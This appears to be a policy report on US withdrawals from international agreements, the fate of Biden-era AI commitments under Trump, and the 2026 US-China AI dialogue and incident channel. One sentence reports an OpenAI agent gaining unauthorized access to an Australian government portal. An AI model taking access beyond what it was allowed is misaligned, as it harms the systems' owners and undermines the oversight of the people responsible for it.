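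By that month WHO had raised 90 percent of its reduced core budget for 2026–27, up from about 75 percent in January, according to APAnews and Cullinan. Tedros said the restructuring was complete and the organization more stable. The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* gives a less optimistic account. WHO spent $3.4 billion in 2025 but took in $3.1 billion, and dues had fallen to 17 percent of the core budget, far below the goal of 50 percent. Donors had also attached more restrictions to their voluntary contributions. WHO survived the exit, but it has less money and less freedom to spend it on emergencies and other priorities that donors neglect.

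### Cooperation without the United States

WHO's members had been negotiating a pandemic agreement since 2021. Trump's 2025 order ended American participation in the talks, and the other countries adopted the agreement that May. It is meant to improve how they prevent and respond to pandemics, but they postponed one of the most difficult parts, an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and other pathogens in return for access to vaccines and treatments. On May 25, 2026, Tedros was still urging governments to finish the annex, according to WHO (2026).

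The exit therefore did not prevent an agreement, and the dispute over the annex has other causes. But the agreement can achieve less without the United States, because several of the world's largest drug companies are based there. The United States also loses its influence over rules that could affect those companies abroad.

The Trump administration prefers to deal with individual governments, arguing that direct agreements give it more control over results. By January 2026 it had signed about 15 health agreements, mostly with African countries and worth an estimated $16 billion, as Fletcher reported in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (2026). These agreements can pay for laboratories and treatment in the countries that sign, and the sum is much larger than the American contribution to WHO. But they follow the closure of USAID, the main American foreign aid agency, so much of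 the money may replace older aid programs rather than WHO's work.

Gostin doubts that the United States will reach agreements with more than a couple of dozen countries. Many new viruses first appear in China, and he asked Fortune, "is China going to sign a contract with the United States?" Doctors Without Borders objects to the terms offered to poorer countries. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports that one of the group's policy directors said American officials had openly made health aid depend on access to minerals.

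Flu vaccines show how difficult it is to replace WHO entirely. Its surveillance network collects virus samples from around the world, and scientists meet twice a year to choose the strains for the next vaccines. CDC scientists took part in the early 2025 meeting, after Trump had ordered the withdrawal. On the day of the exit, a senior health official told reporters that the administration was considering sending scientists to the February 2026 meeting. Schaefer, who defends the withdrawal, wants the United States to keep using WHO's system for spotting new outbreaks because building a separate one would be very difficult.

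## What became of American AI commitments after January 2025

Most of the Biden administration's international AI promises were political commitments, like the Iran nuclear deal, so Trump inherited very little that required a formal exit. The exception was a treaty that the United States had signed but never ratified. The Trump administration revoked the domestic order behind some of the promises, renamed one institution and left most of the rest alone. In 2026 it made AI commitments with China that were equally loose.

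| What Biden left | Legal form | What happened under Trump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order on AI, October 2023 | Domestic order | Revoked on January 20, 2025 |
| Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations, 2023 and 2024 | Political commitments | Never formally disowned, but the United States refused to sign the next summit's statement |
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Political commitment | Apparently never disowned, but the United States refused to sign a later text on the subject |
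| Council of Europe AI convention, September 2024 | Treaty, signed but not ratified | No ratification and apparently no withdrawal of the signature |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes, November 2024 | Political commitment | Continued under a new name |
| Understanding with Xi Jinping on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Political commitment | Apparently never disowned; a broader understanding followed in 2026 |

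### The executive order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies developing the most powerful AI models to report on their training and share safety test results with the government. It also assigned much of the work on testing standards to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. American officials could build on this domestic program when they promised to cooperate with other governments on testing, though the order itself was not an international commitment.

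Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI within hours of his inauguration, which a president can do by signing another order. Three days later he told agencies to find and undo actions under Biden's order that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The administration argued that the order burdened companies with unnecessary requirements and threatened American technological leadership. Republicans had also objected that Biden had based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, without asking Congress for new authority.

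No foreign government had a legal right to object. As with the Paris climate agreement, Trump could change domestic policy first and decide later what to do about the international promises.

### Summit declarations

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 that the most advanced AI models could cause serious harm, and resolved to study the risks together. In Seoul in May 2024, a similar group said it would work on defining when a model's risks become severe and develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris. Neither text was binding, so the United States never had to withdraw from them.

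At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could destroy a young industry, and the United States refused to sign the closing statement, which about 60 countries supported. The British government did not sign either, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

The American refusal to sign the Paris statement did not cancel the earlier ones, but it left little of the process they had started. The summits were already moving away from safety. The French hosts had given the Paris meeting a broader agenda, including jobs, energy use and access to AI, so the American refusal was not the only reason work on risk thresholds lost momentum. The United States endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, which was also voluntary. The administration evidently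 accepts some multilateral texts on AI if they require little of it.

### The safety institutes

The American AI Safety Institute tested models for dangerous capabilities under voluntary arrangements with their developers. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of a network linking it with similar bodies in eight other countries and the European Union. The members adopted a mission statement and planned joint tests, but signed no treaty.

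In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept the institute's voluntary testing, with an emphasis on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess AI systems from rival countries and to resist foreign rules that would burden American companies.

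The international network of AI safety institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. The United States remained a member, which is the clearest case of a Biden commitment surviving in another form. It probably survived because testing was useful to an administration worried about Chinese models and cyberattacks.

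### A signature on a treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature on September 5, 2024, and the United States signed that day. The convention requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. American negotiators helped win a provision that lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. The convention does not cover activities that protect national security.

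Biden left office without ratifying the AI treaty his administration had signed, so the United States never became a party. Signing obliged the United States only not to defeat the treaty's purpose, the same duty Russia had after signing START II. A government can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join, as George W. Bush's administration did in 2002 with a short letter about the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

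Trump does not appear to have sent a letter withdrawing the US signature from the AI convention. His January 2026 list of 66 international bodies to leave included the Venice Commission, which gives constitutional advice under the Council of Europe, but not the convention. He had no practical need to withdraw the signature, since the unratified treaty placed almost no restraint on him. If the signature still stands in January 2029, a new president could resume the process of joining, withdraw the signature or ignore it.

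### Military AI and nuclear weapons

The State Department presented a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, and nearly 60 countries, not including China, had endorsed it by the end of Biden's term. They accepted that senior officials should oversee the most consequential military uses of AI and that armed forces should be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version other governments endorsed in November 2023 did not.

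Trump's administration does not appear to have renounced the declaration. In February 2026, however, the United States and China both declined to sign a separate statement of principles on military AI at a conference in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it.

Biden obtained the promise on nuclear weapons directly from China. When he met Xi in Lima on November 16, 2024, the White House announced that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." China published a similar account. The two men did not sign anything or set up a way to check compliance.

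This commitment required little of the United States because it matched existing policy. In December 2024 Congress added to the annual defense law a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action. Only Congress can remove that statement from the law, whereas a president can abandon the understanding with Xi without consulting anyone.

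Biden left almost no other AI commitments with China. The two governments held only one formal meeting on AI before he left office, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Chinese technology and planning agencies took part in a supporting role. On this account, Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilize relations, as it had once seen climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risks.

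### Trump's dialogue with China

China announced a new AI dialogue with the United States after Trump visited in May 2026. That summer, sources told Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the governments to try to settle basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model," according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

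Neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed eager to restrain its own companies. Trump called fears about AI threatening human survival a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media described American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering meant to help the United States. But AI systems had caused incidents that worried the public in both countries. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal in June.

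American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade talks on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. After the visit ended on September 25, each government published its own list of results. The American list was a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), included AI as its seventh item.

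The passages on AI are three sentences each and nearly identical:

| | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
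| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same technology. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government's version, released a day later, still used "AI". The discrepancy is small, but there is no joint text to settle it or a more serious one.

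The dialogue and the channel are best described as political commitments. Neither government published a signed document, a withdrawal clause or a duration. A lawyer could point out that both used the word "agree," which American officials usually avoid in nonbinding texts, and that international courts look more at what governments intended than at a document's title. But the dialogue requires only an exchange of views, and the promise of a channel is too vague to create much of a duty. The same Chinese list included a more formal step on military communication, a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crises "as soon as possible."

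Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz also found it unclear what information each side would have to give the other. The arrangement can still be useful without firm duties. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts told CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), that its new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

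The American government also immediately set limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### From the launch to Shenzhen

On November 10 Bessent described the dialogue in more detail to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported the speech as the dialogue's launch, although both September texts had already mentioned a "next exchange." Bessent said the governments expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation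 and competition* (2026).

A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that either government should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump spoke there against global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety and for humans to keep control of the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

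The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." He added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. The same week, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

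Bessent's version covers much more than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima, which applied only to nuclear weapons. It may also demand less, because Biden and Xi spoke of human "control" over a decision, whereas a person can be "involved" in an operation by approving a plan that an AI system has prepared and will carry out. Bessent also described the scope inconsistently, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major" actions. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

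Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put more of this in writing.

### What a new president would have to do in 2029

A president who takes office in January 2029 could end the dialogue by not scheduling another meeting, end the channel by not answering it, and drop the understanding on military AI just as easily. As with the Iran deal, none of this would require notice or a vote in Congress. A law in effect since 2023 requires the State Department to report important nonbinding agreements to Congress, but it gives Congress no vote on whether to keep them.

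A new president might prefer to let them lapse without an announcement, which would avoid a public dispute. Announcing a withdrawal would make sense only for a president who wanted credit for leaving, as Trump did with the Iran deal. In either case, China could stop sending its own warnings.

China can leave an agreement just as easily, whether or not the American government changes. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it canceled or suspended eight forms of cooperation with the United States, including military and climate talks. The following February, its defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

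An incident channel might still outlast a change of president if it proved useful. It would cost little to run, and a new administration would have its own reasons to want early warning of a dangerous Chinese model. The renamed testing center survived the last change of government for much the same reason. But the channel has no public record of use yet, so few officials would have a stake in defending it.

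### The case for signing nothing

Some Americans consider this looseness an advantage. Before one of the summits with Xi, *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington research group R Street, urged the administration to talk but not sign anything. On this view, a formal agreement puts a government that honors it at a disadvantage to one that doesn't, especially where violations are hard to detect.

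R Street relies on two precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of warships, and the other signatories had spent years designing their fleets around those limits when Japan left in 1934 and began to build freely. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history.

R Street argues that AI would be harder to police than either. Inspectors could measure a battleship, but a model's parameter count (the number of values adjusted during training) is a poor guide to what it can do. A research program that obeyed a treaty would look the same from outside as one that broke it. R Street also objects to the Treasury's leading role, because officials who usually negotiate tariffs might accept technical limits just to have something to announce at a summit. It favors regular talks, voluntary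 norms and crisis channels, which is close to what Trump and Xi announced in September.

The point about verification is the strongest part of this argument, and anyone who proposes an AI treaty has to answer it, for example by counting chips instead of parameters. The precedents are weaker. Japan gave notice in December 1934 under a withdrawal clause that kept the treaty in force for two more years, so its rivals had time to respond. For most of that treaty's life, the United States had also built fewer warships than it was allowed, largely to save money. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, so the convention did not trick the United States into giving them up. It also had no inspections, so its failure is weak evidence about an agreement that has them.

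The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, R Street's favorite model, was itself created by a signed agreement. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum specifying the cable route, the equipment and how they would divide the costs. In 1971 another agreement required each to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Neither agreement limited how many weapons they could build, and no later president has withdrawn from either. Trump and Xi could similarly sign an agreement that defines an AI incident and specifies who must answer the call, without restricting what American companies develop.

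## What the exits have in common, and what studies find about their cost

Between December 2001 and February 2026, George W. Bush and Donald Trump acted eight times to take the United States out of six international agreements. In the table, an agreement's age runs from its signing or adoption, or for the WHO, from 1948, when the United States joined.

| Exit | Legal form | Age | Inauguration to notice | Notice period | Another party in breach? | Partners' main response | Reversed? |
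| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty, 2001 | Senate-approved treaty | 29 years | 11 months | 6 months | Not alleged | Russia dropped START II and signed a looser treaty | No |
| Iran deal, 2018 | Political commitment | 3 years | 16 months (no formal notice) | None | No, according to inspectors | Europe tried to save it; Iran began exceeding its limits a year later | No; talks under Biden failed |
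| INF Treaty, 2019 | Senate-approved treaty | 31 years | 24 months | 6 months | Yes, Russia, which denied it | NATO supported the exit; Russia also suspended the treaty | No |
| Paris agreement, 2019 | Executive agreement | 4 years | 33 months | 1 year, after a 3-year lock-in | No | The others stayed | Yes, after 107 days outside |
| WHO, 2020 | Executive agreement authorized by Congress | 72 years | 41 months | 1 year | Trump accused China of withholding information | The others stayed | Yes, before it took effect |
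| WHO, 2025 | The same | 76 years | 2 days | 1 year | The same complaint | WHO cut its budget, members raised their dues, Argentina left | Not so far |
| Paris agreement, 2025 | Executive agreement | 9 years | 7 days | 1 year | No | The others stayed | Not so far |
| 1992 climate convention, 2026 | Senate-approved treaty | 33 years | 13 months | 1 year | No | The others stayed | Takes effect in February 2027 |

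Trump moved much faster in his second term. In his first term, he waited 16 months to leave the Iran deal and more than two years before giving formal notice on anything in the table. In his second, he gave notice to the WHO after two days and on Paris after seven. He had already made both decisions once, and no lock-in period prevented him from giving notice.

The number of parties to an agreement partly determined whether a later president reversed an exit. The ABM and INF treaties were in practice agreements between two powers, so they ended when the United States left. A president who wanted them back would have had to negotiate new ones. The Paris agreement and WHO continued with nearly all their members, and Biden could restore American membership with a letter.

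### Three explanations

Weak legal form only partly explains the exits. Obama did not submit the Iran deal or the Paris agreement to the Senate, and the next president left both. But three of the eight decisions concerned treaties that the Senate had approved, and its approval did not stop Bush or Trump from leaving. American membership of WHO never needed a two-thirds Senate vote, yet it lasted 72 years before any president gave notice. How long partners had to prepare depended more on the withdrawal clause than on legal form. Paris, an executive agreement, required a year's notice, twice as long as either arms control treaty.

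An agreement's legal form may also reflect how much bipartisan support it has. A president who can find 67 senators to approve a treaty already has support in both parties, and that support may protect an agreement in its early years more than its legal status does. Obama chose weaker legal forms because he lacked that support.

Republican presidents made all eight decisions, so partisan change looks like a stronger explanation. But Republicans had signed three of the six agreements: Nixon the ABM Treaty, Reagan the INF Treaty and George H. W. Bush the climate convention. Trump made seven of the eight decisions, so the table cannot separate his party's views from his own.

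Over a longer period, presidents of both parties have left agreements. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) counts 115 American withdrawals from multilateral institutions between 1945 and 2020. In one of them, the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in 1996, under Bill Clinton. The count is broad, since it includes funding cuts, as well as treaties that the United States signed but never joined, such as the ban on all nuclear tests.

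The Paris agreement is the best test of whether changes of government explain the exits. Between 2016 and 2026 its text stayed the same, and no president accused another country of breaking it. The United States joined under a Democratic president, left under a Republican, rejoined under a Democrat and left again under a Republican. American interests in the climate can hardly have reversed that often, so a change of government is the only one of the three explanations that fits.

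Shifting interests and other parties' conduct matter more for the arms control treaties, given Russia's breach and the spread of missiles to smaller states. The behavior of later Democratic presidents supports this view. Biden planned deployments that the INF Treaty would have banned, and Obama did not try to restore the ABM Treaty. Obama's inaction is weaker evidence, because restoring the treaty would have required both Russia's agreement and the Senate's.

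Biden also reversed or tried to reverse all three exits from Trump's first term in which no partner had broken the agreement's central terms. He rejoined Paris, canceled the WHO notice and spent more than a year negotiating over the Iran deal. This suggests that an exit lasts when both political parties agree on how the outside world has changed, but may be reversed when they disagree about the agreement itself. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are so few cases and one president was responsible for most of them.

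### Agreements that new governments kept

The table lists only agreements that presidents tried to leave, so it makes international agreements look more fragile than they are. Averell Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* compiles UN records of 2,579 multilateral treaties. From 1945 through 2010, states ratified those treaties 74,255 times and left them unilaterally 572 times, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. Many new governments came to power in those decades, and they nearly always kept the agreements they inherited, including some they disliked.

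Ronald Reagan faced an unusually strong temptation to repudiate an agreement made by his predecessor. On January 19, 1981, Jimmy Carter's last full day in office, the United States and Iran concluded the Algiers Accords, which Algeria had mediated. Iran agreed to free 52 American hostages it had held for more than 14 months. The United States agreed to release frozen Iranian assets and to move claims against Iran from American courts to a new tribunal in The Hague. Iran released the hostages minutes after Reagan took the oath of office.

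The United States then had its hostages back but had yet to carry out much of its side of the bargain. The accords were an executive agreement that Carter, whom Reagan had just defeated, had made with a hostile government. Some critics called them a ransom and urged Reagan to disown them. He had a respectable legal argument for doing so, since international law treats an agreement obtained by the illegal threat or use of force as void.

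After a review of about four weeks, Reagan's administration announced that it would carry out the accords. Reagan suspended the lawsuits by executive order, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement that July in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. American companies stood to gain from this outcome because part of Iran's money went into an account that guaranteed payment of the tribunal's awards. American claimants eventually received more than $2 billion. Repudiating the deal would also have made it harder for the United States to bargain for any future hostages.

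New START, which Obama signed in 2010 and the Senate approved, limited American and Russian deployed nuclear warheads and let each side inspect the other's bases. Trump disliked the treaty but did not withdraw during his first term. He declined a simple extension because he wanted China to join and the limits to cover more kinds of warheads. When Biden took office on January 20, 2021, the treaty had 16 days left. He and Putin extended it by five years, the longest period it allowed. Biden needed no Senate vote because the approved text provided for an extension.

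The extension preserved the limits better than it preserved the inspections. Both countries had paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation during the war in Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the limits on numbers but stopped sharing data, and the United States withheld its own data in response. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if Trump did the same. The two governments reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

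Trump therefore did not have to give notice, cite extraordinary events or defend a decision to leave. A change of government had saved New START in 2021, because the incoming president wanted to keep it and could act quickly. Five years later, it expired without any action by Trump. Its expiry removed the last binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals, but it would not appear in a list of withdrawals.

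AUKUS, a security partnership among Australia, Britain and the United States, has survived changes of ruling party in all three countries. Scott Morrison, Boris Johnson and Joe Biden announced it in September 2021, with a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The Australian Labor Party took office in 2022, the British Labour Party in 2024 and Trump in 2025. The Pentagon began reviewing the plan in June 2025, but that October Trump assured the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that it would go ahead.

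Labor had backed AUKUS within a day of its announcement, while in opposition, so Albanese inherited a plan he already supported. The plan also suits an American president who wants allies to pay more, because Australia has promised about $3 billion for American shipyards and began paying years before it will receive a submarine. The harder decision comes in the early 2030s, when the United States is due to sell Australia submarines that the US Navy may want. American law requires the president to certify before any transfer that it will not weaken the American fleet, so a president could withhold the submarines without leaving the partnership.

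Each incoming government here had its own reasons to keep the agreement. Reagan could get American claims paid, Biden could keep limits on Russian warheads, and Trump could collect Australian money. None of the three agreements required much of voters or companies at home, whereas opponents of the Paris agreement associated it with energy regulations.

### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

Canada, like the United States, has left a climate agreement after a change of government. It ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 under a Liberal prime minister, Jean Chrétien, and promised to bring its average emissions for 2008–2012 to 6 percent below their 1990 level. Stephen Harper, a Conservative who had opposed the protocol, took office in February 2006. By then emissions were far above the target, and the Liberals had done little to reduce them.

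Harper waited almost six years to withdraw Canada from the Kyoto Protocol. He led minority governments until May 2011, and in 2007 the opposition parties passed a law requiring a plan to meet the protocol's target. His government gave notice on December 15, 2011, seven months after winning a majority, and repealed the law the following year. Law professor Daniel Turp challenged the withdrawal, but a federal court held that the decision belonged to the executive.

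The environment minister, Peter Kent, had a serious argument that the protocol could not control global emissions because it set no limits for the two largest emitters, China and the United States. Kent estimated that to comply, Canada would have to spend about C$14 billion on foreign emissions credits, which would not have reduced emissions in Canada. The protocol's one-year notice period ended on December 15, 2012, sixteen days before the target period closed, so Canada had left before anyone could formally find that it had missed its target.

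Other governments, including China's, criticized the decision, but no other country withdrew. Canada stayed in the 1992 climate convention and joined the Paris agreement in 2016 under another Liberal prime minister, Justin Trudeau.

Canada's exit is evidence against the idea that a stronger legal duty makes an agreement last. Kyoto's target was binding, and missing it carried a penalty in the next period, so a government that expected to miss it had a reason to leave. The Paris agreement has no such penalty, so a government that misses its target can stay. Trump withdrew the US anyway, which suggests that removing the legal burden takes away one motive for leaving but not the political ones.

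### What leaving does to later agreements

Schmidt's study is the most direct test of whether leaving a treaty harms a state's reputation, making others less willing to make agreements with it. Withdrawals are public, so if governments simply learn from an exit that a state is unreliable, they should all become more cautious. Schmidt argued that the treaty's remaining members would react more strongly than other countries because they have kept their own promises, have to defend the treaty in public, and bear any material loss.

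Reactions to the American exit from the Iran deal show the difference. Iran's president said the United States had destroyed mutual trust. The prime minister of Australia, which was not part of the deal, expressed regret but added that "President Trump had promised that, foreshadowed that, for a long time."

Schmidt tested the argument on the first unilateral exits from each treaty between 1945 and 2010, a total of 222 cases. He left out later exits because one departure can prompt others. He matched each remaining member with up to five countries outside the treaty that had similar power, trade and political systems and a similar record of joining treaties with the departing state. He then counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties each group later ratified, and compared the change in the two groups.

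Over seven years, members ratified 7.9 percent fewer of these treaties than the matched outsiders. The gap was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and reached 9.8 percent after four years. Outsiders showed no significant change. In a summary of the published article, Schmidt puts the drop among members at 7 to 8 percent.

For a typical treaty with about 25 members, this means 339 ratifications over seven years instead of 368. The loss is modest and spread across many treaties, most of them obscure.

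Relations might already have been deteriorating before the exit, and that might have caused it. Schmidt checked this by repeating the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier, and found no drop. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the estimates fell to between 2 and 3.4 percent when he used ordinary regression models without the matching.

The drop was larger when a major power left, and when the treaty had many members or was the charter of an international organization. Exits from economic and security agreements also reduced cooperation on other subjects, while exits from environmental and human rights agreements had less effect outside their own fields.

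The drop was about the same whether or not the departing state changed its leader within the following six years. Partners seem to blame the country as well as the leader, which would limit how much of the damage a new leader can repair. France was an exception. Its NATO allies joined fewer treaties with it after Charles de Gaulle pulled out of an agreement on allied forces in 1966, but cooperation had recovered by 1972, two years after his death.

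Schmidt's data includes none of the exits in the table above. He excluded bilateral treaties, such as the ABM Treaty, and commitments that are not legally binding, and his records end before Trump took office. The American exits from the Paris Agreement and the WHO have several features that were associated with a larger drop, but their effect would be hard to measure with his method. Nearly every country belongs to both, so there are almost no outsiders to compare with the members.

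A second study, *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (Schmidt, 2024), found that after a member leaves a treaty, the remaining members reform it more often to keep it working. But the exit also reduces reforms in similar treaties with comparable members, because damaged relations make those negotiations harder. The second effect is larger, so withdrawals on balance slow the making of international law.

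The WHO's 2025 pandemic agreement could be an example of progress after an exit. In the policy brief *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) suggest that governments might not have agreed on such a broad treaty if the United States had taken part in the talks. This is possible, but the talks had begun years before Trump's order and left one of the hardest parts unsettled.

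### When states leave organizations, and what it costs them

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas searched news reports and archives for withdrawals from 534 international organizations and found 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. The rate did not rise over time, even though the number of organizations grew. About half the countries that left an organization later returned to it.

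They see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move. A state becomes dissatisfied, fails to win changes from inside and then threatens to leave. The threat is most attractive to a country whose preferences have moved away from those of other members and whose power is declining, because its bargaining position will only get worse. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10 percent of these threats. In 2018, for instance, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. He won lower costs for the United States and canceled the exit before it took effect.

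Populism and nationalism did not consistently cause states to leave international organizations across the century. Many nationalist governments never left one, and states were no more likely to leave organizations with strong enforcement powers than other organizations.

The bargaining account fits some American exits better than others. Trump gave Russia a 60-day ultimatum before leaving the INF Treaty, and he gave Europe until May 2018 to help fix the Iran deal. The account fits the Paris exit poorly, because each country already set its own target and Trump could have weakened the American one without anyone's consent. It also doesn't fit the notices of January 2025 well, because Trump ordered them on his first day back in office, before any new talks could have failed.

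*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that analysts who assess political risk for investors rate a country as riskier after it withdraws from an international organization. Other states also become less likely to sign treaties with it or to elect it to a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The study finds that material losses from leaving economic organizations are limited on average, partly because states tend to leave when they have less to lose.

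These findings suggest that leaving a treaty can damage a country's reputation beyond the remaining members, since the risk analysts were not parties to the treaties. That does not necessarily contradict Schmidt, who measured only how governments behave. But the effect at the Security Council cannot apply to the United States, which has a permanent seat, and its large economy probably softens any effect on investors.

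One state's exit usually does not prompt others, although a powerful state's exit is more likely to. Eight countries followed Britain out of the UN's industrial development agency between 2012 and 2017. By comparison, only one country has so far followed the United States out of WHO.

Withdrawals also rarely destroy an organization. In an earlier article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that the exit of founding members can hasten an organization's end, whereas the exit of economically powerful states seems to help it survive, often because the organization reforms or the state returns. The United States is both a founder and an economic power in many of the bodies it has left, so these findings suggest opposite effects for its exits.

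Heinkelmann-Wild argues that institutions last after an American exit when other powerful members are willing to lead or when the institution has resources and authority of its own. They do worse when the United States can still damage them from outside. His statistical analysis of American withdrawals supports this.

The Iran deal fits the account well, because Washington could punish European companies for trading with Iran whether or not it was in the deal. The Paris Agreement gave Washington less leverage over the countries that stayed. He also counted WHO as resilient in early 2021, but Biden had just canceled the US exit. The completed exit of 2026 is a harder test, and WHO has survived it with a much smaller budget.

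### New leaders and their voters

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examined whether democracies are unreliable partners because they replace their leaders often. The study covered bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001, and counted a change of leader only when the new leader drew support from different groups in society than the predecessor had. Such a change made non-democracies more likely to break an alliance before its scheduled end, but made no difference in democracies.

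Michaela Mattes and Ashley Leeds later extended the work to alliances, economic sanctions, voting in the UN General Assembly and trade, covering 1919 to 2018. Democracies were at least as steady as other states in every area except trade, where new leaders with different supporters changed policy in democracies too.

Mattes (2023) gave two reasons for this steadiness in an interview, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*. A democratic leader needs a large coalition, which is likely to overlap with the predecessor's. Legislatures, courts and civil servants can also block or slow changes. She noted that Trump attacked NATO throughout his first term but stayed in it, partly because Congress strongly supported the alliance.

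The second reason applies only weakly to most American withdrawals, because a president can usually leave a treaty without Congress. Alliances also have unusually broad support, so their record may be a poor guide to agreements on climate or health.

Mattes worried that polarization could weaken the first reason. If the two parties' voters no longer overlap, a new president has less incentive to stay near the center. She was especially concerned about policy becoming a matter of "undoing what the other side has done." The three American reversals on Paris closely resemble this pattern.

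The historical record in the study of alliances also suggests that non-democratic US partners, such as China or Russia, are more likely than democracies to break their commitments when a new leader with a different base of support takes over. Agreements with them can look stable because many years can pass without a change of leader.

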